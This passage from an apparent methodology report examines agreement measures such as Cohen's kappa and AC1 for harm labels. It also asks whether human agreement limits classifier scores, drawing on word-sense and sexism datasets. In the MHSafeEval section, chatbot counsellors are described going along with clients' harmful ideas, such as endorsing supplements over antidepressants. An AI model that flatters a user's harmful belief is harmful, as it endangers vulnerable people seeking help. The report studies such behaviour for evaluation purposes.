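| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 |

The annotators are equally skilled in every row, but their agreement score falls sharply as harm becomes rarer because their "harmful" labels become less reliable. In the bottom row, most of the outputs they flag are safe, and when one annotator flags an output, the other also flags it less than one time in five.

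The formula also means that a team can raise kappa by picking a sample with more harmful outputs. The two people who checked answers for Mishra and colleagues marked 15% and 10% of their sample as harmful, but only 3.66% of the full dataset has that label. Unless they were stricter than the model that labelled the rest, their kappa of 0.66 is probably higher than it would be on the whole dataset.

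The common label can also be the harmful one. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots as mental-health counsellors, using simulated clients who steered the conversation towards harm. GPT-4o-mini graded the severity of each dialogue from 1 to 5, with 2 or above counting as harmful. To check the grades, two experts independently judged 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not, and the researchers dropped any on which an expert was neutral. GPT-4o-mini agreed with expert A on 86.8% of the remaining dialogues, with a kappa of 0.327. Its agreement with expert B was lower, at 80.0%, but the kappa was higher, at 0.387.

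The paper doesn't print the underlying counts, but its precision and recall figures are enough to recover them:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and expert both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Only the model says harmful | 5 | 14 |
| Only the expert says harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Both say not harmful | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 90 |

Expert A found 82 of 91 dialogues harmful. A program that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert 90.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4o-mini did. With expert B, the same program would have agreed only 74.4% of the time, less often than the model did. Kappa therefore ranks the two results more sensibly than raw agreement does. Lee and colleagues describe the model's alignment with both experts as strong, which is hard to reconcile with the model recognising only four of the nine dialogues that expert A considered harmless.

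The difference between the two kappas is too small to mean much, though. The 95% confidence interval for the model's kappa with expert A runs from about −0.03 to 0.68 by the York notes' formula. If the model had matched expert A on just one more of the harmless dialogues, that kappa would have been 0.41 and the order would have flipped. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, warn that kappa becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in chance agreement once it passes about 0.5. Chance agreement with expert A is 0.80.

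Coarser labels would not have helped these experts, who had only two to choose from. They agreed least on dialogues in which the counsellor went along with a client's harmful idea. In one, the client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people prefer supplements. This is a dispute about whether there is any harm, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the 100-output example.

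Lee and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the counsellors' replies. They describe its agreement with GPT-4o-mini as near chance for five of the eight chatbots, where it was not significantly different from 50%. But with two labels, chance agreement is 50% only if at least one judge calls exactly half the replies harmful. If both judges called 90% of them harmful, chance agreement would be 82%, and 50% agreement would be far worse than chance.

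### Alternatives to kappa

Kappa has a second oddity, which is harder to defend. It can be higher when two annotators have less similar standards, even if they agree equally often. Suppose they agree on 60 of 100 outputs. If one marks 60 outputs as harmful and the other marks 70, kappa is 0.13. If they mark 60 and 30, it is 0.26. Feinstein and Cicchetti described both problems in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares several proposed alternatives.

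The simplest chance-corrected score, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With two labels, S is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it no longer depends on how common each label is, but it also adds no information beyond raw agreement. *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S* (2012) proves that at least one merger will always raise this score too, so researchers can still search for mergers that make their agreement look better.

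A more popular alternative is AC1, from Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet argues that kappa overcorrects because it treats every label as a possible guess, when annotators guess only on the items they find hard. He can't observe which items those are, so he estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the annotators use the labels. If h is the average share of outputs they mark as harmful, chance agreement under AC1 is 2h(1 − h). This is 0.5 when the labels are evenly split and close to zero when one label dominates.

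In Gwet's example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, and they disagree about the other seven. A close relative of kappa gives −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd, while AC1 gives 0.94. Gwet may be right about a medical trait that nearly everyone has. But if the common label were "safe", only one annotator would have flagged each of the seven disputed outputs, and a developer who wanted examples of harm would have none that both accepted.

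Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2h(1 − h), is the probability that two independent annotators who use the labels at the same rates would *disagree*. As a result, if raw agreement stays the same, AC1 rises as one label becomes more dominant. When both annotators use one label 90% of the time, they must agree on at least 80% of items. At that minimum, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Vach and Gerke therefore object to describing AC1 scores with Landis and Koch's terms, such as "substantial", which were meant for kappa.

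Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala invented. It squares the number of items the annotators agreed on for each label, adds the squares, and divides by the sum of the products of the annotators' totals for each label. They found it steadier than kappa when labels are unbalanced. But like AC1, it stays close to raw agreement when nearly all the agreement is on one label.

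The remaining option is to report agreement on each label separately. For the harmful label, agreement is twice the number of outputs that both annotators marked harmful, divided by the total number of harmful labels they gave. When one annotator is a model, this equals its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.

The *MHSafeEval* counts let us compare all of these on real labels. The last column is for the imaginary program that calls every dialogue harmful.

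| Measure | Model and expert A | Model and expert B | "Always harmful" and expert A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% | 90.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Chance fixed at one half | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| B-statistic | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "not harmful" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model scores higher than a program that never reads the dialogues only on kappa and on agreement on "not harmful". Agreement on the rarer label is easier to interpret than kappa, but it isn't corrected for chance, it covers only one of the two labels, and here it is based on very few dialogues. Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't report several measures together. Publishing the four counts would remove the need to choose between measures, since every figure in the table can be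 calculated from them.

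## Whether human agreement limits machine performance

Other researchers shared Brown and colleagues' view that human agreement limits how high a program can score. But the idea began as a claim about how well researchers could test programs, and that claim is much easier to defend.

### From a limit on measurement to a limit on machines

In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) wanted to show that two programs they had built could tell word senses apart. They needed a minimum score that any useful program should beat and a maximum above which a test could no longer separate good programs from better ones. For the minimum, they used a program that ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most common sense. On words with more than one sense, it was right 75% of the time on average.

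"Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs" estimates maximum performance by assuming that "our ability to measure performance" depends mostly on getting reliable judgments from people. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences into piles by the sense of a noun and agreed only 68% of the time. The simplest program scored 75%, so judgments like these could hardly show that a better program was an improvement on it.

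Gale and colleagues responded by making the task easier. Five people looked at 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia. Both lines in a pair contained the same word, such as "antenna", and the judges only had to decide whether it had the same sense in both. On average, they matched the majority's answer 96.8% of the time. (Counted pair by pair, like Jorgensen's figure, their agreement comes to about 94%.)

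The maximum therefore depended on the test, and a better test could raise it. Gale and colleagues made the same point about programs that label words by part of speech. They took the programs' scores, already close to the accepted human agreement figure of 95%, as a reason to refine the test. Kilgarriff's later example of the two linguists showed that people could agree more than 95% of the time. Yet Gale and colleagues also wrote of an "upper bound on performance", as if the limit applied to the programs themselves.

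Boguslav and Cohen collected six statements of the idea, and both versions appear among them. Resnik and Lin claimed only that agreement limits what researchers can measure. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim, who were designing a program to grade software requirements, called agreement figures "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". Boguslav and Cohen looked for a study that had established the limit, as did a professional search service. Neither found one, and none of the papers that asserted the limit had cited a source for it.

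Researchers continued to claim that human agreement limits machine performance after Boguslav and Cohen disputed it in a paper that other researchers had cited only seven times by March 2022. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list 15 papers from 2017 to 2021 that repeat the claim, including one of Richie's own, along with university lectures. *Consistency is Key* (2023) cites Boguslav and Cohen for the statement that agreement frequently serves as an upper bound. Researchers do often treat it as one, but Boguslav and Cohen were arguing against doing so.

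The belief that human agreement limits machine performance can also waste money. In 2015, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen collected a new set of human ratings of word similarity, partly because programs had reached the level of human agreement on the older sets. Richie and colleagues point out that if that level is not a limit, researchers could still have used the older ratings to distinguish better programs from worse ones.

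### Independent errors and shared errors

Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an output is harmful, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A machine that is always right agrees with each of them 90% of the time, more often than they agree with each other. The majority vote of three such annotators is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, so the machine agrees with that vote 97.2% of the time.

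The machine doesn't have to be perfect to score above 82%:

| Machine's true accuracy | Score against one annotator | Score against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 77.2% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 82.0% | 87.8% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 97.2% |

A machine scored against one annotator's labels exceeds the human agreement rate of 82% only when it is more accurate than the annotators, but a machine scored against the majority label exceeds it at an accuracy of 84%, still clearly below theirs. A machine can therefore beat human agreement just because the reference labels are more accurate than any one person's. A fairer comparison is with the score another annotator would get against the same reference labels, which is 87.8% here.

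Agreement does limit the annotators' accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume that when one annotator is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. The probability that they agree is then at least the product of their accuracies. Two equally accurate annotators who agree on 82% of items can therefore each be right on at most √0.82 of them, or 90.6%.

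Xu and colleagues also prove a minimum for the machine's true accuracy. They assume that when the reference label is wrong, the machine is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. Its true accuracy is then at least as high as its score. If that score is above the annotators' maximum, researchers can conclude, without knowing the right answers, that the machine is more accurate than the average annotator.

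The formula was applied to published results for language models from 2018 to 2020. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, the annotators' accuracy was at most 87.9% by one version of the formula and at most 90.4% by a more cautious version, while the best model scored 91.9%.

On another task, judging whether sentences were positive or negative, the best model beat the annotators' maximum only with the coarser labels. With five grades, the annotators' maximum was 66.0% and the best model scored 59.1%. With only "positive" and "negative", the maximum was 93.9% and the best model scored 97.1%. But the two-label version also leaves out neutral sentences, and Xu and colleagues' confidence that the model was better than the annotators was only 47% to 62%, depending on the method.

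Annotators can agree perfectly and still be wrong if they make the same mistakes. Suppose they all mark any mention of an overdose as harmful, even in first-aid advice, and this rule gives the wrong answer for 10% of outputs. If they make no other errors, they agree on every output and kappa is 1. When scored against their labels, a machine that learns the rule gets 100% despite being wrong on 10% of outputs, while a machine that is always right gets only 90%.

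Xu and colleagues' method fails in this case because the machine that copies the rule is wrong whenever the reference label is wrong. They recommend testing their assumptions on some items with known answers. They could do this for pictures of coloured shapes, where anyone can count the shapes, but harm labels rarely have such answers.

Annotators make both random and systematic errors. Reidsma and Carletta found in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that machine learning can tolerate low agreement if the disagreements look like random noise. If the disagreements follow a pattern, the model learns it along with the real patterns in the data, and its scores look better than they should. A kappa of 0.8, the usual threshold, doesn't rule this out, because kappa can't detect a mistake that all the annotators share.

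### Machines that exceeded human agreement

To find real cases, Boguslav and Cohen used a search service to go through about 100 papers that reported both human agreement and a machine's score. Six of them, four from biomedicine, described a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The systems' median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75. In one paper, people judging whether speakers in real trials were lying had a kappa of at most 0.20, and a program did far better.

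In another case, a contest on extracting events and dates from clinical notes, the organisers also measured how well individual annotators matched the adjudicator. That is the fairer comparison, and a few programs beat even that figure.

Systems that exceeded human agreement were exceptions. When Boguslav and Cohen added the systems that had not exceeded it, the median score fell to 0.64, while median agreement stayed at 0.75.

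The choice of measure may also explain why some of the 20 were ahead, because the papers mostly used F1 for machines and an agreement score, often kappa, for people. Boguslav and Cohen defend this by noting that kappa equals F1 when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a text. But several of the papers involved sorting items into a few classes, where chance agreement is high. If the labels are evenly split, annotators who agree on 82% of items have a kappa of 0.64. A machine that agreed with each annotator just as often would have an F1 of 0.82 and would appear to be well ahead.

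Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure for both. In their first simulation, every item has a number drawn from a bell curve. Annotators are more likely to answer yes to items with higher numbers, but each answer is partly random. Two annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model, trained on the combined labels, predicted the answers to the test items. Over 100 runs, average F1 was 0.67 between the model and the annotators and 0.58 between the two annotators. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

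The model agrees with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other because it always gives the likelier answer. Suppose each annotator labels an item "yes" with probability 0.7. The two annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), but a model that always labels the item "yes" matches each of them 70% of the time. Since the two simulated annotators follow the same rule, they could equally be one person labelling the items twice, so a model can agree with a person more often than that person agrees with themselves.

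Richie and colleagues then varied four things to make the simulation more realistic: how much the annotators' thresholds for saying yes differed, how random their answers were, how much they relied on information hidden from the model, and whether the model's own answers were partly random. The model fell short of human agreement in eight of the 54 combinations. In all eight, the annotators used information that the model lacked, and in seven, the model also answered partly at random. A safety classifier that sees only a chatbot's last reply might also fall short of human agreement if the annotators read the whole conversation.

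When the annotators' thresholds differed, the model's lead grew because its threshold fell between theirs. This could easily happen with harm labels. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, a classifier with a threshold in between will match each of them more often than they match each other. That lead would not show that the classifier's threshold was right. In the sample from Mishra and colleagues, Gemini agreed with the two people 94% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time.

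Human agreement helps predict a machine's score but does not limit it. Across Richie and colleagues' runs, the correlation between the annotators' agreement and the model's score was 0.48. Boguslav and Cohen found a correlation of 0.81 among the 20 systems that exceeded human agreement, but part of that comes from selecting only those systems. Pairs of random numbers will also have a correlation of nearly 0.5 if one keeps only the pairs in which the second number is larger. The correlation of 0.51 across all of Boguslav and Cohen's systems is better evidence.

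The original claim about measurement is also correct. In the example with three annotators, a perfect machine can't score above 97.2%, because 2.8% of the reference labels are wrong. Once machines are accurate enough, label errors start to determine which one scores highest, as happened with word senses.

### Word senses after the 80% mark

By 2020, researchers usually gave 80% as the human limit for WordNet's fine senses, although some teams of annotators had agreed more often, as on the nouns and adjectives in Senseval-2. *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation* (Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues, 2021) put human agreement between 67% and 80% and called it a typical upper bound, but also reported programs that scored above it. A program called EWISER was the first to pass 80%, in 2020, using extra training data. ESCHER reached 80.7% in 2021 with only the standard training data.

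These programs still made mistakes that no fluent reader would make. *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation* (Maru, Conia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind", in which ESCHER labelled "wind" as moving air. Another leading program labelled "a couple", in a sentence about therapy clients, as a small indefinite number.

Maru and colleagues tested seven programs on 7,253 words in context and found 541 that all seven got wrong. On these, the programs chose WordNet's first-listed sense 63% to 80% of the time, but it was correct in only 2% of cases. The researchers then built a test of 370 items whose correct senses were neither first in WordNet nor present in the usual training data. The best program scored 54.1%.

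The test labels had errors too. A linguist reviewed 500 of the items that every program had missed and left only 45% of the labels unchanged. The label was wrong for 18% of the items, another sense was equally good for 20%, and WordNet had no suitable sense for 14%. The linguist left 75% of the labels unchanged on items that at least one program had solved.

The linguist accepted the existing label 91.1% of the time, excluding technical faults and gaps in WordNet. Maru and colleagues propose this as a better estimate of human performance than 80%. It is probably too high, because accepting an existing label is easier than choosing the same one independently. But if people can reach about 90%, the programs that passed 80% had only exceeded an old estimate of human performance.

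### Language models and lexicographers in 2026

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, checked the corrected labels again. Eight versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each chose a sense for the 4,917 items in Maru and colleagues' main test. For 363 items, at least six versions chose a different sense from the existing label. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these items separately, without knowing which sense was the existing label. For 307 of them, at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, which became the reference label and replaced a different one in 211 cases. The researchers dropped the other 56 items.

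They then scored the same answers against all three sets of labels:

| Reference labels | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | ConSeC (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Corrected by Maru and colleagues | 91.8% | 91.9% | 84.2% |
| Corrected again in 2026 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 84.9% |

About ten points of the language models' apparent error came from the original labels. Some of GPT-5.5's final gain came from the method, because only labels it disagreed with could change. But Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released after the selection, gained almost as much. On the 2022 labels, both models scored about the same as a human expert. Meconi and colleagues (2025), whom Philippov and colleagues cite, had an expert label 400 of those items, chosen at random. The expert scored 91.25%, and the older GPT-4o scored 82.5%.

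Wrong labels had also held back the earlier programs, which learned from SemCor, one of the two sets of labels that Ng and colleagues compared in 1999. GPT-5.5 relabelled SemCor and changed 21% of the labels. Philippov and colleagues changed nothing else when they retrained three of these programs on the new labels, and the programs' scores on the original human-labelled tests rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The long plateau around 80% was therefore partly due to mistakes in the training data, which could be corrected without making the senses broader.

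Each of the 307 settled items has labels from three lexicographers, so Philippov and colleagues could compare people and models directly. They calculated kappa for every pair among the three lexicographers and three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then merged the fine senses that the lexicographers and models had already chosen into coarse senses, and calculated kappa again.

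| Senses | Between experts | Between models and experts | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine (WordNet) | 0.600 | 0.551 | 0.788 |
| Coarse (the researchers' own list) | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.932 |

On fine senses, the models agreed with the experts slightly less than the experts agreed with one another, and the difference was statistically significant. (The paper also gives the 0.551 figure as 0.549.) On coarse senses, there was no detectable difference.

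The same items show how easily a model can seem to beat human agreement. All three experts chose the same fine sense for 124 items and two of the three did for the other 183, so a pair of experts agreed on about 60% of items on average. The models matched the majority's choice on 65% to 68% of items, which is higher than 60%, but each expert matched it on about 80% on average. The experts' figure is inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, but the models also had lower kappas than the experts on fine senses.

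These items make up about 6% of the test and were selected because a model's answer differed from the label. The agreement figures therefore describe unusually hard cases and can't be compared with the old 80%. Removing the items on which the experts reached no majority also raised their agreement. The lexicographers' screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or programs had marked as plausible. The lexicographers were told to use the highlights only for navigation, but nobody measured whether the highlights made them more likely to choose the models' answers.

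The coarse result depends somewhat on the list of senses. The researchers used one from Glite, a company that employs most of them and is building a dictionary for language learners. They had made the list before the study, and it matches the divisions in five professional dictionaries better than the alternatives they tested. It is also the only list on which the models' kappa with the experts was higher than the experts' kappa with one another. On three public lists, it was lower by 0.010, 0.013 and 0.044. None of these differences is significant. The evidence suggests that the models were about level with the experts on coarse senses, but not that they were better.

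Merging senses again raised agreement among the three experts. The share of the 363 items on which all three agreed rose from 35.5% to 63.1%, and Fleiss's kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740. Merging senses at random into groups of the same sizes raised kappa by 0.093 on average, nearly half of the 0.203 gain, so part of the improvement came from having fewer senses. As in most of the earlier studies, nobody labelled the sentences with the coarse senses directly.

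The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the experts, and much more than the experts agreed among themselves. Philippov and colleagues attribute this to biases the models share because they learned from overlapping text. In a sentence about a "180-page negotiation text", all three models labeled "negotiation" as a discussion, while all three lexicographers labeled it as the activity of negotiating. A developer who used the three models as annotators would have seen perfect agreement on that item and had no reason to check it.

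## Three levels of labels for sexist posts

A set of labels for sexism is the closest match, among labels for harmful text, to fine word senses grouped into coarse ones. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 20,000 posts, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), and a contest to build classifiers with it. People wrote the posts on Reddit and the social network Gab, so EDOS is not direct evidence about model outputs. But the posts have labels at three levels of detail, so we can see how human agreement and classifier scores change from coarse labels to fine ones.

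### The labels and the annotators

At the first level, a post is labeled sexist or not sexist. At the second, a sexist post gets one of four categories: threats, derogation, animosity (subtler sexism) or prejudiced discussion, which denies or justifies discrimination. The third level divides these categories into 11 subtypes. One subtype of animosity is backhanded compliments, such as "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

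Kirk and colleagues trained 19 annotators, all women, to apply detailed guidelines rather than their own opinions. Three of them labelled each post. At the first level, a small group of experts made the final decision whenever the annotators disagreed. At the lower levels, the experts stepped in only when all three annotators chose different labels, so a two-to-one vote was final and the fine labels had less checking. In total, 4,854 posts (24%) were labelled sexist. That share is high because the researchers had used keywords and existing classifiers to find likely examples.

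### How often the annotators agreed

Before the main labelling, the researchers compared the trained annotators with crowd workers on 200 posts with known answers, 57 of them sexist. The table shows how often each group's majority vote was correct. The last two columns cover only the sexist posts.

| | Sexist or not | Category | Subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained annotators | 96% | 84% | 72% |
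| Crowd workers | 30% | 28% | 14% |

The trained annotators' scores are probably inflated, because they had to pass a test on these posts to get the job. The crowd workers did badly even on the coarse label. They called almost everything sexist, so they labeled 96% of the sexist posts correctly but only 4% of the others.

People who haven't learned what counts as sexist find even a yes-or-no label hard to apply. For *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had a different group of crowd workers relabel 1,600 posts from EDOS and a misogyny dataset. On the yes-or-no label, the workers' Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score similar to kappa, was 0.02. Their majority vote matched the original label on 70.8% of posts, while answering "no" every time would have matched 78%.

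We can calculate the trained annotators' agreement from figures in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024). At the first level, the majority's label matched the final one on 96.6% of posts, and the label with the fewest votes matched it on 85.1%. These are the same label when the annotators were unanimous, and exactly one of them is the final label when the annotators split, so the annotators were unanimous on 96.6 + 85.1 − 100 = 81.7% of posts. Any two of them agreed on about 88% of posts, and Fleiss's kappa is about 0.68.

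Agreement on subtypes was much lower. Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025), in *Explaining Matters*, counted the three annotators' votes on each sexist post. By their figures, all three chose the same subtype on about 17% of the posts, two of the three agreed on 45%, and all three differed on 38%. In the test set, the share of posts on which all three agreed ranged from zero for three subtypes to 33% for casual slurs. All three differed on 15 of the test set's 18 backhanded compliments (83%), and on 79% of the 91 in the whole dataset.

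Some of this is disagreement about whether a post is sexist at all, because an annotator who thought it wasn't gave it no subtype. Pandya and colleagues' figures imply that all three annotators called about 3,400 posts sexist, or 70% of those that ended up with that label. The sexist posts therefore divide roughly as follows:

- On 30%, at least one annotator thought the post was not sexist.
- On 53%, all three thought it was sexist but did not all choose the same subtype.
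- On 17%, all three chose the same subtype.

Merging all the subtypes into "sexist" would settle the disagreements in the middle group, which is the largest, and leave those in the first.

Merging the subtypes into the four categories would settle fewer disagreements. Pandya and colleagues had an expert review 100 EDOS posts on which annotators disagreed, and the expert considered 76 of the disagreements valid, mostly because more than one label fitted. Annotators often hesitated between aggressive attacks and casual slurs. Both subtypes include gendered insults, but they differ in whether the writer meant to attack women. Aggressive attacks belong to the derogation category and casual slurs to animosity, so merging subtypes within each category would not settle this disagreement. The ten best contest entries often confused the same two subtypes.

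### Machine scores at the three levels

Kirk and colleagues scored classifiers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels with equal weight. Their best baseline was DeBERTa, a language model they trained first on two million unlabelled posts and then on the labelled ones. Depending on the level, between 63 and 84 teams qualified for the final rankings.

Two later systems did better than most of the winners. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write extra training posts and combined the votes of several models. Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, trained a small language model to label posts. When its predictions were uncertain, a larger model wrote arguments in several roles, such as linguist and psychologist, and another model made the final decision.

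| Macro F1 | Sexist or not | Four categories | 11 subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Best baseline, 2023 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Best contest entries, 2023 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Extra training posts, 2025 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Simulated panel, 2025 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt, 2025 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Model scores fall at each level, as human agreement does. The human labels have not changed since 2023, yet the best score on subtypes has risen from 0.32 to 0.60, so disagreement among annotators was not what limited the baseline to 0.32.

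The 2025 scores also don't look low compared with the annotators' own. On the sexist posts in the test set, two annotators chose the same subtype only 33% of the time. Experts sometimes picked a subtype that none of the three annotators had chosen, and Khan and colleagues' counts imply that the average annotator matched the final subtype on at most 57% of posts. The panel system's F1, weighted by the number of posts in each subtype, is 0.62. That is roughly the level of an individual annotator, although the system had an easier task because it was given only posts already known to be sexist.

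### Other reasons for low scores on fine labels

More labels lower the score a classifier would get by guessing, but this explains only a little of the drop. If we rescale each column so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1, the best results become 0.86, 0.66 and 0.58. The gap between the first and third levels shrinks from 0.32 to 0.28.

Macro F1 weights every subtype equally, however rare. Four subtypes, including threats of harm and backhanded compliments, together account for 69 of the 970 sexist posts in the test set, or 7%, but for 36% of the weight in macro F1. Alajmi and Pergola's small model, without the panel, has a macro F1 of 0.42 on subtypes, which rises to 0.53 when the scores are weighted by number of posts.

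Classifiers also have few examples of these subtypes to learn from; the training set has only 56 threats of harm. Goldzycher (2023), in *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, repeated posts from the rarer subtypes during training, which raised macro F1 from 0.43 to 0.47. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definitions of the five rarest subtypes and had it write variations on real posts. Their system's score rose from 0.52 to 0.60, though they justify their choice of tie-breaking model by its test scores, which probably inflates the result slightly. Neither method made the human labels more consistent.

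The contest's organisers also removed all non-sexist posts from the data for the lower levels. Classifiers at those levels therefore couldn't mislabel a sexist post as harmless, but they had only 3,398 training posts instead of 14,000. Annotators had disagreed over whether a post was sexist for 30% of the posts kept for the lower levels, compared with 18% of the whole dataset.

Some of the errors come from wrong reference labels, even at the first level. The ten best entries all disagreed with the reference label on the same 162 test posts. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of these posts and decided that the label was wrong in 24.

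### Agreement and scores for each subtype

If disagreement among annotators makes a label hard for machines, the subtypes that people disagreed on most should have the lowest F1 scores. The table shows Khan and colleagues' agreement figures for the test set beside Alajmi and Pergola's F1 scores, with and without the panel.

| Subtype | Posts | All three annotators agreed | F1 without panel | F1 with panel |
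|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 16 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Incitement to harm | 73 | 19% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Descriptive attacks | 205 | 18% | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Aggressive attacks | 192 | 17% | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Dehumanising attacks | 57 | 18% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Casual slurs | 182 | 33% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gender stereotypes | 119 | 8% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0% | 0.23 | 0.97 |
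| Condescending advice | 14 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 21 | 5% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Supporting discrimination against women | 73 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Without the panel, the prediction seems to hold. The rank correlation between F1 and the rate at which pairs of annotators agreed is about 0.84. But the correlation between F1 and the number of posts is almost the same, 0.83, because people also agreed more on the common subtypes. Eleven subtypes are too few to separate the two explanations. Gender stereotypes are a useful exception. They are fairly common, but annotators seldom agreed on them, and the model scored fourth best on them. Kirk and colleagues also say they can't tell whether classifiers confuse subtypes because the subtypes are similar or because some are rare.

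With the panel, the correlation with agreement disappears (−0.16). This is mainly due to backhanded compliments and condescending advice, which together contain 32 posts and account for 83% of the panel's gain in macro F1. The F1 scores imply that the system found all 18 backhanded compliments with only one false alarm. For seven of those posts, none of the three annotators had chosen the final label.

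Other researchers should reproduce the jump before anyone relies on it. A machine could in principle apply an expert's definition better than the annotators did, but the model that gave the panel's verdicts scored only 0.28 on the subtypes when used alone. The panel also made the system worse at recognising support for mistreatment or discrimination. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that these subtypes depend on boundaries particular to EDOS, which the trained model had learned but the panel had not.

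### A further distinction that people found easier

In EDOS, annotators make a narrower version of the same judgment at each further level. *SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) added a different kind of distinction to a dataset of 8,969 comments from the Chinese social network Sina Weibo. Three PhD students labelled each comment as sexist or not. For sexist comments, they chose one of four categories and marked whether the target was an individual or a broader group. Agreement was 82.3% on sexism, 76.8% on category and 85.5% on target. The higher agreement on target suggests that the students found this extra distinction easier than deciding whether a comment was sexist.

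It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Jiang and colleagues name Cohen's kappa, but the percentages are more likely to be some form of raw agreement. The paper gives separate figures of 71.8% for sexist comments and 96.1% for the rest, which can't be kappas because kappa with only two labels is the same for both. It also calls all its results "substantial", although a kappa of 0.82 or 0.86 would be "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

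If so, correcting for chance changes the comparison. About a third of the comments are sexist, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.61 for whether a comment is sexist. Nearly two-thirds of the sexist comments target individuals, so kappa for the target is about 0.67. For the four categories, kappa is probably between 0.60 and 0.65, because one category covers more than half of the sexist comments. Agreement is still slightly higher for the target, but choosing among four categories no longer looks harder than deciding whether a comment is sexist.

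The machine scores come in a different order, with a best macro F1 of 0.78 for sexist or not, 0.47 for target and 0.36 for category. Unlike the EDOS organisers, Jiang and colleagues kept the non-sexist comments in all three tasks, as an extra class. A classifier therefore had to detect sexism before it could get the target right, and the low target score may have little to do with how well it tells individuals from groups.

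## Agreement in datasets of labelled model outputs

People wrote the posts in both sexism datasets. For AI-generated text, most published agreement figures are for the coarse label, which records whether an output is harmful. Some research teams also asked finer questions about the same outputs, which allows a fairer comparison of coarse and fine labels.

### How often people agree that an output is harmful

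*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has the largest set of labels. About 70 crowdworkers read a language model's answers to provocative questions and checked each answer against 14 categories of harm. An answer counted as safe only if it was safe in all 14. An average of 3.34 workers labelled each of the 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. Workers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe. About 45% of the labels were "safe", so chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was about 0.63.

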